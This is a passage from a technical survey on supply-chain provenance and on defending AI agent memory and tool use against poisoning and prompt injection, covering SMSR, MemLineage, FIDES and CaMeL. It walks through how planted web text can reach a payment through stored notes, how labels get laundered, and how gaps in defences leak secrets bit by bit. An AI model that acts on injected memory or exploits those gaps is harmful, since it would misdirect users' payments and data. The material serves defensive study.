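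in-toto, which Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, covers the steps in between. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the permitted steps and the keys that may carry them out. Whoever performs a step signs an attestation, a statement that gives the hashes of the files that went in and came out. The verifier checks that the files going into each step match those that came out of an earlier one. From this the verifier learns that the authorised parties report an unbroken chain from source code to package. An authorised party can still lie about what happened inside its own step.

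SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how far to trust such reports. In version 1.2, build level 1 requires only that a record of the build exists. At level 2, a hosted build service must produce and sign the record, which makes it harder for a developer to forge. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing keys out of reach of the code it is building. If the service is sound, the verifier learns which repository and build instructions it used. A separate source track grades how a project controls changes to its code, up to mandatory review by two people.

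Developers lose signing keys, and users struggle to tell which keys to trust. Sigstore replaces long-lived keys with certificates that last for minutes and tie a signature to a login, such as an email account or a build job. It also records each signature in a public log. The log is a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on up to a single root. Changing any old entry would change the root, and a verifier needs only a short list of hashes to confirm that a signature is in the log. Account owners who check the log can spot signatures they never made.

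These logs follow a design called Certificate Transparency, which Benjamin Dowling, Felix Günther, Udyavani Herath and Douglas Stebila analysed formally in 2016. They defined four security properties and proved that the design has them, assuming nobody can find hash collisions or forge signatures. For example, a dishonest log operator can't show different histories to different people without leaving evidence, as long as those people compare what they see. The proof doesn't cover whether the log's entries are true.

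Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust the build service. If the same source code, tools and instructions always produce identical bytes, independent parties can rebuild a package and compare hashes. A match shows that the package came from that source code, unless everyone's tools share the same fault.

### Valid records of malicious software

Ken Thompson described such a fault in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example is a compiler with hidden code that adds a secret password to the login program when compiling it. When the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds the hidden code to that version too. The attacker can then delete the hidden code from the source, and an infected compiler will still add it to compilers built from the clean source. Anyone who rebuilds with an infected compiler gets the same infected result, so the hashes match.

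David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling is a partial answer. A second, unrelated compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting program then compiles the same source code. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compilation involves no randomness, the final result is bit-for-bit identical to the suspect compiler's executable. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation includes a formal proof, produced with an automated theorem prover, that a match means the executable corresponds to its source code. The proof assumes that the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick. The method also can't detect malicious code in the source itself.

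In the xz case of 2024, the problem was the person signing. xz is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years, became a maintainer, and then released two versions with a backdoor into SSH, the usual remote login service. The release archives contained a build script, missing from the public repository, that unpacked hidden code from files that looked like test data. Jia Tan's signature on the archives was valid, and anyone rebuilding from them would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archives with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but an engineer, Andres Freund, instead found the backdoor while investigating why logins had become half a second slower.

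On 11 May 2026, an attacker published malicious TanStack packages with valid SLSA provenance. TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for web developers. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) counts 84 malicious versions published in six minutes. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) reports that one of the affected packages has over 12.7 million downloads a week, and that this is the first documented case of malicious packages with valid SLSA provenance on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages.

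The framework's website, SLSA (2026), describes how the attack happened. The attacker opened a pull request (a proposed code change) and got their own code to run inside the trusted repository. That code put poisoned files into a cache that the project's build jobs share. When TanStack's genuine release job later loaded the cache, the attacker's code took the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish to npm. The attestations gave the correct repository, workflow and version reference.

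This closely resembles the supplier example. An untrusted run writes to a store, and a trusted run later reads from it and acts with its own authority. SLSA's rules for build level 3 forbid one build from planting cache entries that another will use. But that is a requirement on the build service, and checking an attestation's signature doesn't test whether the service meets it.

### Keyed tags on stored notes

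Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, brings a simple form of signing to agent memory. Every write goes through a server that holds a secret key K and attaches a tag to each entry:

τᵢ = HMAC_K(contentᵢ ‖ session_idᵢ ‖ timestampᵢ)

HMAC is a hash that depends on a key, and ‖ means joining strings end to end. At retrieval, the system ignores entries without a valid tag. By Sharma's Proposition 1, an attacker who can add entries to the database but does not know the key K produces a valid tag with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁶. The proposition assumes that nobody without K can tell HMAC's output from random bits.

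That bound applies only to new entries. An attacker who can also read the database could copy a genuine old entry with its tag, and the copy would pass the check. If a supplier has changed banks, enough copies of the old account number could push the current one out of the search results.

The tag also doesn't record where the content came from. It shows that an entry went through the server, as the March note did. In Sharma's tests, on 15 questions about an invented company's policies, tags cut the attack success rate from 93–100% to zero for false entries inserted directly into the database. When an ordinary user planted the same claims through the agent, the server tagged them as usual and the rate stayed at 93–100%.

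Sharma also formalizes the case against content filters as a theorem that any such filter will accept some false note. The theorem needs an exception for a filter that rejects everything, as one of Sunil and colleagues' did, because it accepts no false notes.

Against users who write through the agent, SMSR adds a vote. The system retrieves m tagged entries, draws k of them at random and has the model answer from those alone. It repeats this several times, and a second language model judges each answer correct, malicious or neither. The most common verdict decides which answer the user gets. If t′ of the m entries are poisoned, a single draw avoids all of them with probability

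p_clean = C(m − t′, k) / C(m, k),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. The certificate is an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, equal to the probability that more than half of the draws contain poison. With one poisoned entry among 20 and five draws of five entries each, p_clean is 0.75 and the limit is 10.4%. Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials. With two poisoned entries the limit rises to 40.2%, and with three to 68.4%. The certificate therefore covers the effect of a given number of poisoned entries on one answer. It can't identify those entries, and an operator has no direct way of knowing how many there are.

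The proof also wrongly assumes that an attack succeeds only if more than half of the runs return malicious verdicts. The algorithm picks the most common of three possible verdicts, so with seven runs, three malicious verdicts can beat two correct ones and two that are neither. In the worst case, this raises the limit from the published 7.1% to about 24%. A more practical concern is that the judge receives only the question and the answer. Each test scenario came with a known false answer, but in real use it's hard to see how the judge could recognise a false company policy.

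In one of Sharma's tests, the attacker planted each claim just by talking to the agent, which then wrote the poisoned note itself. The server tagged the note like any other, and it reached the victim's search results in every trial. The vote reduced attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%, but it takes ten model calls per question instead of one and lowers accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%.

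### Signed notes with a derivation graph

A signature establishes who wrote a note but not what the writer had been reading. Ouyang and Hou (2026) try to close this gap in *Memlineage*. Each entry stored in their system, MemLineage, contains the text, the writer, a trust level, a list of parent entries and a timestamp. The writer (the user, the agent or a tool) signs the whole record, so editing the trust level in the database invalidates the signature. A Merkle log, like those used in Certificate Transparency, keeps the history. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves its original record in place.

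The parents form a graph. An entry p is a parent of c if p was in the model's context when the agent wrote c, and a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 estimates how much p influenced c. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, with 1 and 2 for trusted and untrusted derived entries. The level of a new entry is

trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p),

where the bracket is 1 if the weight exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. A new entry therefore takes the worst level among its influential parents. Ouyang and Hou's Theorem 1 covers chains of such steps. If a path leads from an entry at level 2 or 3 to c, and every weight along the path exceeds τ, then c is also at level 2 or 3. The proof is a short induction, since each step passes on at least the parent's level. The theorem adds little to the rule itself, and its practical value depends on the weights.

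Without the threshold, this would be Denning's join. The threshold excludes any parent whose weight is too low, along with that parent's label. Ouyang and Hou call τ a "declassification threshold". For integrity, the corresponding step is an endorsement, which here depends on a score and happens without anyone authorising it. They propose three ways to set the weights. The coarse method gives weight 1 to everything in the retrieved notes and tool output, which makes the threshold irrelevant. The second has another language model judge each parent's influence. The third uses the model's internal attention values, which requires access to the model's weights. Ouyang and Hou leave testing this third method to later work.

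When the model proposes a sensitive action such as a payment, the gate checks the labels of the notes that the action's arguments mention. The monitor attaches these labels, so the gate doesn't depend on the model's account of its sources. Only showing the label to the model would be much weaker. The Agentic AI Foundation cites tests by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev in which a warning that stored context came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%.

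Further rules specify which origins may supply each argument of each tool. If an argument breaks a rule, the gate can refuse the action, ask the user, replace the argument with a trusted value for the same field, or remove the untrusted notes and let the model try again. In the supplier case, the gate would trace April's account number through the March note to the web page, then refuse the payment or substitute the number from an authenticated invoice. But because the gate checks only the origins of the arguments, it would apparently miss the earlier two-account program, in which a stranger's page determines which of two trusted numbers is used.

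Ouyang and Hou's main test covers three attacks and gives these attack success rates:

| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Entry through a trusted writer | Text laundered through a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signatures and log only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MemLineage (coarse weights) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test is a script with no language model, and each cell has one fixed outcome. It confirms that the code matches the design and shows what signatures alone will miss. The evidence from real models is more limited. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither did, but in samples this small the true rates could still be as high as 16% and 28%, respectively.

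Ouyang and Hou also tested six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, using an agent set up to trust whatever its tools return. The attack succeeded in all six pairs both without a defence and with signatures alone, and in none with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six tasks when the gate simply refused, and four when the gate replaced the bad arguments. The replacement values came from the benchmark's answers, which stood in for the invoices that a real bank connection would have to supply.

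Checking one entry when it is read or written takes well under a millisecond. Producing a log proof may become a problem in large stores, because the time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the log, from 16 microseconds with 16 entries to 299 with 256, although Ouyang and Hou describe the growth as logarithmic.

The paper describes several cases where the defence fails. A new note counts as trusted if no parent's weight exceeds τ, so when τ is 0.3, an external parent with a weight of 0.2 does not pass on its label. In a chain of five summaries whose weights shrink by 30% at each step, from 0.9 to 0.22, the label disappears at the last step. A note that the agent saves without listing any parents is trusted from the start.

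The implementation makes such losses more likely. By default, it takes a new note's parents only from the most recent retrieval, so an untrusted note from an earlier retrieval can be missing from the list of parents while its text is still in the context window. If the software can't reach the judge model, it assigns a low weight. Under Ouyang and Hou's rule, a weight below τ removes the untrusted label, although they describe assigning a low weight as the safe choice.

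A strict mode closes the gaps found in testing. It sets the threshold to zero for listed parents, lowers it for long chains of summaries, and refuses sensitive actions based on notes without parents. The refusals also affect reminders the user typed in directly, which have no parents, so the user has to confirm them again. No setting can recover a parent that the software failed to record, and the agent's signature on a note with a missing parent is still valid.

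## Defining which content is the agent's own

The March note is the agent's own in the sense that it has a valid signature from the agent's key, but its content came from a web page written by a stranger. A monitor that treats the agent's own notes differently from other text needs a definition of "own" that settles such cases.

### Four candidate definitions

The simplest definition is that an item is the agent's own if the agent's model generated the text. The March note qualifies, but so would a word-for-word copy of the web page generated by the model. The definition also excludes some of the agent's most reliable records, such as the line "paid invoice 118 on 4 April" that ordinary code writes to the store after a payment. And it has to refer to this agent's calls to the model, because the stranger may have used the same commercial model to write the web page.

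An item could instead count as the agent's own if the agent computed it only from trusted inputs. This is the idea behind integrity labels, and it correctly excludes the March note. But it also excludes "In March I read a page that gave the account as 4471", which accurately records what the agent did. It admits a note in which the model misreads a trusted invoice and swaps two digits, and a number copied unchanged from the user's message, although that is the user's statement and not the agent's. The model's weights are also an input to everything it writes, and developers train them largely on text from the web. If the weights count as untrusted, the agent has no content of its own, so the designer has to declare them trusted.

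A definition based on signatures counts the March note as the agent's own, because the agent would sign it in a system like Ouyang and Hou's. The threat model in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of authorisation in multi-agent systems, shows why this definition is too weak. It assumes that every agent has an authenticated identity but that an attacker may control everything an agent's model outputs, so the attacker's content could carry the agent's genuine signature. The definition also excludes notes that the agent wrote before it had a key, and notes that the memory software later merged or reworded without signing them again.

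The last candidate is endorsement by an authorised party. Under this definition, the March note is not the agent's own until someone with authority over payments confirms the account number. This is the safest of the four for deciding about payments, and *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) builds on it with a memory system that treats as trusted only what the user typed and exact values that someone has confirmed. But it works badly as a definition of the agent's own content. Confirming the number doesn't change where it came from, and an employee in a hurry may confirm a fraudulent one. A harmless working note about which supplier websites need a login would never count as the agent's own, because nobody would bother to review it.

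A monitor can separately record who generated a text, what could have influenced it, whose key signed it and who approved it, so it seems better not to choose one of these facts as the definition of the agent's own content. A single "agent" label usually preserves only who generated the text, which is the least useful of these facts when the agent is about to make a payment.

### Origin and authority as a type

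A type can carry the facts that matter most at the gate. Let Item(o, a) be the type of a text with a set of origins o and an authority a. The authority is either *inform*, which lets the agent use the text in an answer, or *act*, which also lets the text fix an argument of a payment. Such a type is called indexed, because o and a are part of the type, much as some languages make an array's length part of its type. A minimal version for the purchasing agent needs five functions:

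```
from_user : Text                          → Item({user}, act)
from_web  : Text                          → Item({web}, inform)
generate  : Item(o₁, a₁), …, Item(oₙ, aₙ) → Item({agent} ∪ o₁ ∪ … ∪ oₙ, inform)
confirm   : Item(o, inform), Click        → Item(o, act)
pay       : Item(o, act)                  → Payment
```

The first four are constructors. They are the only functions that create items, and only the monitor may call them. Languages such as Haskell can enforce this by letting a module export a type while hiding its constructors. The rest of the agent's code can store items and pass them around, but it can't create one with an arbitrary label.

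In the supplier case, the page enters as Item({web}, inform), and the model's note about it becomes Item({agent, web}, inform), a type the payment tool doesn't accept. If an employee confirms the number, the note's authority rises to *act* but its origins stay {agent, web}, so an auditor can still see that the number came from the web.

Text from *generate* never gets more than *inform*, even if every input came from the user. If the model retypes an account number that the user entered, the program can't use the model's copy to make a payment and has to pass on the user's original item. The earlier typing rules for branches must still apply.

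The program reads the March note from a database in April, so the compiler can't determine the note's label. It can only check that the program tests the stored label before calling *pay*.

The checker also can't determine where a text came from when it first enters. Whatever the monitor passes to *from_user* gets the label {user}. If that included the marketing prompts that Microsoft found, every later check on them would succeed. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) states that all its guarantees depend on correct labels, which the monitor assigns by the authenticated channel each entry came through, never by its content. Jiang and colleagues draw the line more narrowly, trusting text that the user typed but not text that the user pasted, and a type checker would accept either policy.

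### What follows from "the agent says"

In 1993, Martín Abadi, Michael Burrows, Butler Lampson and Gordon Plotkin published a logic for access control that distinguishes making a statement from establishing that it is true. Its formulas refer to principals, the parties that hold permissions and are accountable for how they use them. *AuthorityLens* (2026) applies the term to people and AI agents, provided that their contributions can be attributed individually.

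The formula "A says p" means that principal A vouches for the statement p. "A says q" follows from "A says p" and "A says (p → q)", but p does not follow from "A says p" alone. Deriving p also requires the premise "A controls p", which is shorthand for (A says p) → p and expresses the decision to believe A about p.

Let p be the statement that the supplier's account is 4471. After the March session, the evidence justifies this record:

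agent says (page says p)

The note the agent stored amounts to "agent says p". Deriving that from the first formula requires the agent to accept that the page controls p, and nobody decided that it does. The summary loses its source at this step. Even then, "agent says p" doesn't imply p, so a gate that requires p will refuse the payment unless it has something like "finance says p" together with "finance controls p".

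Delegation can undo this protection. If A speaks for B, then "A says p" yields "B says p" for every p. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adapts such logics to AI agents and describes full delegation as an unconditional "speaks-for". If the finance department delegated to the purchasing agent in that way, the March note would become a statement by the finance department, and the payment would go through. The framework also has narrower kinds of delegation, including ones that are limited to certain resources or require several principals to approve.

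The dependency core calculus, which Abadi published with Anindya Banerjee, Nevin Heintze and Jon Riecke in 1999, connects this logic with type systems. It has a type T_A(p) for values of type p that carry the label A, and Abadi later showed that one can read T_A(p) as "A says p". A program of a given type then serves as a proof of the corresponding formula. In simplified form, the calculus offers two operations on labelled values:

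```
wrap : p                      → T_A(p)
use  : T_A(p), (p → T_A(q))   → T_A(q)
```

The second operation opens a labelled value only to compute another value with the same label. No operation removes the label, so for an arbitrary p there is no program of type T_agent(p) → p, and therefore no proof that p follows from "agent says p". Denning's join has the same effect.

The *wrap* operation derives "agent says p" from any established p, even if the agent never mentioned p. In this calculus, "agent says p" therefore means that p follows if one believes the agent. A monitor still needs a signature or a log entry to show that the agent wrote something.

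### Evidence for what an agent says about itself

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar separation to an agent's statements about itself, its user and named third parties. In its example, an outside document contains the claim that the user prefers to disclose data publicly. The agent condenses this into the user's profile and later, in another session, tells the user that they asked for public sharing.

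He and Yu's system stores evidence and claims as the vertices of a graph, with an edge from each item to whatever depends on it. Nobody can edit a vertex after the system accepts it. Each vertex has a role, a period of validity and a scope that limits who may see it and for what purpose. Most also carry a structured statement. The nine roles fall into three groups:

| Group | Roles | Example for the purchasing agent |
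|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event, attributed report | A message that the user sent through an authenticated channel |
| Derived | Deterministic derivation, memory interpretation, recorded belief | A summary of that message |
| Unverified | Model prior, unverified retrieval, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis | The supplier's web page |

A promotion creates a new vertex in a different role, records exactly what it depends on, and leaves the old vertex in place. An attributed report can lead to a memory interpretation, but turning that interpretation into a recorded belief requires explicit authority to commit the agent to it. A model prior, which the model produces from its training, can become a hypothesis.

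Under every policy, a new vertex can't have a grounded role if any item it depends on has an unverified role. The agent therefore can't store the supplier's web page as something the user reported.

As He and Yu write it, though, the condition covers only direct dependencies. A policy could let an interpretation draw on a web page and then let a report draw on that interpretation, and neither step would violate the condition. Denning's join would rule out the second step. The condition doesn't, although none of the promotions He and Yu list includes that step.

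Generated text has no standing as evidence by default. A model can draw on its training, its prompt or a page it has just retrieved, and nobody can list and authenticate everything that contributed to a sentence. He and Yu express this as

CanGenerateₘ(φ) ⇏ φ ∈ Φ(h),

where m is the model, φ is a statement and Φ(h) is the set of statements accepted in version h of the store. The fact that the model can produce a statement doesn't put it in the agent's history. It follows that replacing the model leaves the accepted claims unchanged. Acceptance doesn't imply truth either, and a lack of support doesn't imply falsehood.

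Before a reply goes out, a component called the mediator extracts every statement of the relevant kind and looks it up. The result is "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", with extra flags for conflicting, outdated or withheld records. The mediator releases a statement if it exactly matches a supported claim that the recipient is allowed to see. Otherwise, it can ask the model to revise the statement or give a standard reply, such as that there is no record. With a suitable log entry, the purchasing agent could say that it had read the supplier's page in March, but not that the finance department had approved the account. The mediator checks only what the agent tells people, so a payment would need a separate check.

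If someone revokes a source, a claim keeps its support as long as one complete set of its recorded dependencies survives. Revoking a source is like setting its variable to zero in Green and colleagues' polynomials. For claims that need corroboration, two items count as independent only if they share no original source. A copy on a second website passes this test unless the graph records the copying, and the polynomials have the same limitation.

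He and Yu prove two propositions on paper. The first is that every accepted claim has a finite trail back to recognised sources or to explicit markers for missing ones, assuming that the system records all dependencies. The second is that every reply the mediator releases obeys the release rules, assuming that the mediator finds all the relevant statements in the text and interprets them correctly. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting the second assumption, since people can imply a claim without stating it. He and Yu call the result conditional.

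They tested the design on 24 cases they wrote by hand, 19 with an unsafe statement and five with a legitimate one. The unsafe cases include a prompt injection, an invented summary, an expired permission and several records from a single source. A rule that trusts anything stored released all 19 unsafe statements, and a rule that checks only source tags released 18. The typed mediator blocked 17 and replaced the other two with a notice that the records conflict. It released all five legitimate statements.

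These results show that the code follows its specification on cases designed for that specification. The test doesn't use a language model or extract anything from ordinary prose. The code reads ready-made lists of original sources instead of tracing them through the graph, and it leaves out the origin checks for grounded roles. How well the approach would work in a real agent is still unknown.

### Where other systems put agent-written text

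Two other systems use typed records to make memory more accurate, but don't consider an attacker. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemIR, which separates word-for-word excerpts, search cues and claims into different types and counts a claim as factual only if it has a supporting excerpt. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) keeps the original conversation unchanged and treats the facts that a model extracts from it as beliefs open to revision. Both systems organise what the agent stores and retrieves, whereas He and Yu restrict what it may say.

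The types seem to help with ordinary recall. On BEAM-100K, a test with long conversations, MemIR averaged 48.3 points against 40.7 for the next best system. On questions from another test, LoCoMo, that require combining several facts, MemIR with GPT-4.1-mini scored 70.2, below the best rival's 74.8, as graded by a language model.

| System | Labels or types | Place of agent-written text |
|---|---|---|
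| SMSR (Sharma) | Valid tag, no valid tag | Gets a valid tag like any other entry |
| MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou) | Trusted, trusted derived, untrusted derived, external | Takes the worst level among its influential parents; trusted if it has no parents |
| TMA-NM (Louck) | Untrusted, agent, trusted | May inform but not act; becomes untrusted if any source is |
| PerMIT (Jiang and colleagues) | User-typed, untrusted, confirmed, agent-composed, community-confirmed | The agent can read it, but it can't authorise a sensitive action |
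| *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu) | Nine roles in three groups | Hypothesis if it comes from the model alone; interpretation if it condenses a report |
| MemIR (Jin and colleagues) | Page, span, handle, time, pivot, claim | Factual claim if an excerpt supports it |
| Eywa (Joshi) | Evidence, signal, candidate, belief | Candidate until it passes a check against the source |

The labels in the last two rows describe what kind of record an item is, not how much anyone trusts its source. A sentence from the supplier's web page and one from the user could both be word-for-word evidence. Either system could therefore accept the March note if the page's text were among its evidence, because the page contains that account number.

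TMA-NM and PerMIT each have a separate label for agent-written text and give it little authority. MemLineage has no such label.

### Errors that no attacker caused

Suppose the agent reads a genuine invoice with account number 4471 and saves a note that records the number as 4417. The note is wrong even though every input was trusted, the agent signed it, and a complete derivation record would correctly name the invoice as its source.

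*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes what influenced an output from what supports it. The invoice influenced the note but doesn't support it. The survey calls content that derives from a source but isn't supported by it an "attributable hallucination". Integrity labels track influence, so detecting this error requires a different check that compares the note with the source.

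Eywa performs such a check. Ordinary code first finds values like dates, amounts and identifiers in the original text. When a model later proposes a fact, the system tests whether those values match, whether the wording overlaps with the source, whether the subject appears there, and whether the fact keeps any negation or uncertainty in the source. The number 4417 should fail because it doesn't occur in the invoice.

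In an audit of 132 proposed facts, Joshi reports that the check rejected 11, mostly because they overlapped too little with the source or contained invented values. About two thirds of the proposed facts contained no value that code could match exactly, so only the looser tests applied to them. Exact matching can also miss errors. If a document lists two suppliers and the model assigns one supplier's account number to the other, the fact could pass because both the name and the number are in the source.

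Some errors arise only when the agent combines notes, even if each note is accurate and properly sourced. Jin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how many screenplays a woman named Joanna has written. Her conversations mention a first screenplay, a later project and a recent work, and an agent with unstructured notes may count one screenplay several times.

Limiting the authority of agent-written text contains some of these errors but does not detect them. In PerMIT, an account number that the model writes out must exactly match one that the user typed or confirmed for that tool, so 4417 would not reach the payment tool. Louck also allows the agent's notes only to inform, but the published decision procedure blocks a payment only when untrusted items favour the value in question. A number misread from a trusted invoice has no untrusted source, so the procedure would apparently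 let the payment through.

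## Carrying labels through a language model

In the four-line supplier program, the checker treated the language model as an ordinary function whose output takes the label of its input. That works when the input is one web page, but an agent's model receives the whole context window and computes each new token from all the tokens before it. Nobody can prove that a given passage in the window had no effect on a particular word of the output. The only label certain to be safe for the output is therefore the join of the labels of everything in the window.

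### Label creep

Suppose someone asks the purchasing agent to check a supplier's delivery times and then pay invoice 118 to the account on file.

| Step | New text in the window | Its label | Label of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | T | T |
| 2 | The supplier's web page | U | U |
| 3 | The account number from the company's records | T | U |
| 4 | The model's call to the payment tool | U | U |

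In step 4, the model copies the right account number from the company's own records. Its copy still gets the label U because the web page was in the window when the model wrote the number, so a gate that requires trusted arguments refuses the payment even if the page was harmless. Any note the agent saves at the end of the session also gets the label U. This is usually called label creep. Labelling individual values was meant to avoid the drawbacks of the low-water mark, but they return when a model reads everything in one window.

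Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured the cost of this. They work at Microsoft and study the planner, the part of an agent program that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. Their basic planner updates the session's label with every message:

ℓ_session := ℓ_session ⊔ ℓ_message

Each reply from the model takes the session's label. A tool's result, and anything the tool writes to storage, takes the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. If the store keeps these labels, the March note would still be U in April. The policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.

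In AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o and no attacker, enforcing such policies cut the share of tasks that the basic planner completed from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% for Slack.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps untrusted text out of the planner's window. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the session's label. It leaves trusted fields visible, but if showing a field to the model would raise the session's label, it stores the field in a variable outside the window and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#fetch_0.body`.

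The model can use such a name as an argument, and FIDES fills in the stored value, with its label, just before the call. A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument, and the policy can treat each argument differently. A messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted message text. In the example above, the payment to the account on file now goes through because the web page never entered the window. A payment to an account number stored in `#fetch_0.body` still fails if the policy requires that argument to be trusted.

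The approach builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison described in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

Hiding is enough for tasks that the same tool calls can solve whatever the data contain, which Costa and colleagues call data independent. Sending someone a summary of three emails is data independent because the quarantined model can write the summary into another variable, which the planner passes on without reading. Creating a calendar entry only if an email contains a meeting request is data dependent because the planner needs information about the email to choose the next step. In AgentDojo, 5% of the workspace tasks and 44% of the banking tasks are data dependent.

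For these tasks, FIDES offers constrained inspection. The planner puts a question to the quarantined model and fixes the form of the answer, for instance yes or no, or one item from a short list. The software that generates the answer then rules out every other output. The answer's label records this form as well as the level of trust, with forms ordered by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

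A policy may let the planner read an untrusted yes-or-no answer and still take consequential actions, on the grounds that the outsider has influenced only one bit. Such a policy endorses the answer because of its size, without anyone approving its content.

One bit can still do damage, as in the earlier two-account program, where a yes-or-no answer from the web page decided which account the agent paid. The label also doesn't record how many bits have come through, because joining the labels of two yes-or-no answers gives the same label as one answer. Fourteen answers are enough to specify any four-digit account number. An attacker would need the planner to ask fourteen suitable questions, which is unlikely if the planner chooses them from the user's request, but the label would be the same if it asked them.

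The guarantee that Costa and colleagues give for their label tracking is called explicit secrecy, and it is weaker than noninterference. Suppose a run starts from stored data d₁, and let g be the combined effect on the store of exactly the tool calls made in that run. Explicit secrecy requires that

if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂),

where =_L means that two stores agree on all public data. Repeating the same calls with different secrets must leave the public data unchanged. But the definition keeps the series of calls fixed, so it ignores anything an observer could learn from which calls the agent makes. Suppose an agent reads the company's confidential bank balance and visits a lender's website only if the account is overdrawn. The web address is public, so the visit passes a rule that checks the labels of arguments, yet the lender can infer the overdraft from the visit. Costa and colleagues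 accept this gap because full noninterference would in effect forbid any call with public effects once the agent had read a secret. They also assume a deterministic model.

In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every attack in the same environment. With policy checks off, they counted 152 successful attacks against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks on, they counted none against either, after reviewing the cases by hand and discounting some that the benchmark had misclassified. But unlike a real company, they could mark a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a mislabeled field.

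The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, checks on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the performance lost to label creep, about 8 percentage points on average. It does worse in the travel environment, where the policies let many tools run in an untrusted session and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model of the same period, the average advantage over the basic planner doubled to 16 points. Better models won't remove all the remaining failures, because some are refusals the policy is designed to produce. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what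 an attacker would want. The tests left out the mechanism that restricts the form of answers, so they provide no evidence about constrained inspection.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates a privileged from a quarantined model. Its privileged model writes a whole program from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. For the purchasing task, the program might be:

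```
page     = fetch(supplier_site)
delivery = ask_quarantined("What is the delivery time?", page)
account  = records[supplier].account
pay(account, invoice_118.amount)
```

The web page's author can't add a step, because the program exists before the agent opens the page, but can still influence the values the program uses. If the user had asked the agent to pay the account given on the supplier's site, the third line would take the account number from the page and the attack would need no extra step. CaMeL's interpreter therefore also keeps labels on values and checks them when the program calls a tool.

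Garby and colleagues separated the effects of planning first and tracking labels in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, a program written for the user's task would never make the calls the attack needs, so planning first should be enough without any labels. Only the other 47 pairs test the labels. A system can therefore get a high overall score on this benchmark even if it tracks labels poorly.

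They also found an exception among the 97, a task that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policy checks off, the model wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, in effect a small interpreter for whatever commands the file contained. The model wrote this program before the agent read the file, but the file's author still controlled what the program did.

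CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and Garby and colleagues found other gaps besides the branch that its labels miss. Inserting an untrusted value into a string literal produces a trusted string, so a line that formats an account number from a web page for display could make it trusted. Another gap lies outside the interpreter, where ordinary Python code without labels starts another attempt when a policy stops a program. Whether the policy stops the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and an attacker who can keep the loop going can extract the whole secret.

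With policy checks on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the banking runs that finished, but the checks also halve the number of tasks it completes.

### A calculus for agents and its theorem

Garby and colleagues' own language, LLMbda, labels the conversation with the model and lets programs divide conversations as they need, rather than building in a split between two models. Sending a message raises the conversation's label to the join of its old label and the message's label, and the reply takes the conversation's label. The command `fork` runs part of a program on a temporary copy of the conversation, and `clear` empties a conversation. To ask about an untrusted page safely, a program forks the conversation, clears the copy, asks its question there and keeps only the answer. The answer is labeled U, while the main conversation stays T.

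When a reply is program code, the interpreter runs it with the program-counter label set to the conversation's label, so code that an attacker may have influenced can't compute a trusted value without an endorsement. The interpreter also blocks any message sent from inside an untrusted branch if the conversation is still trusted. This check stops the old Fenton trick, which gets past CaMeL.

Since the model samples its replies, a program has a probability for each outcome, and the probabilities add up to less than 1 if it might never finish. Take two versions of a web page, and let μ and ν be the outcome probabilities that an observer of trusted data alone would see in each case. The noninterference theorem says that some third set of probabilities ω covers both:

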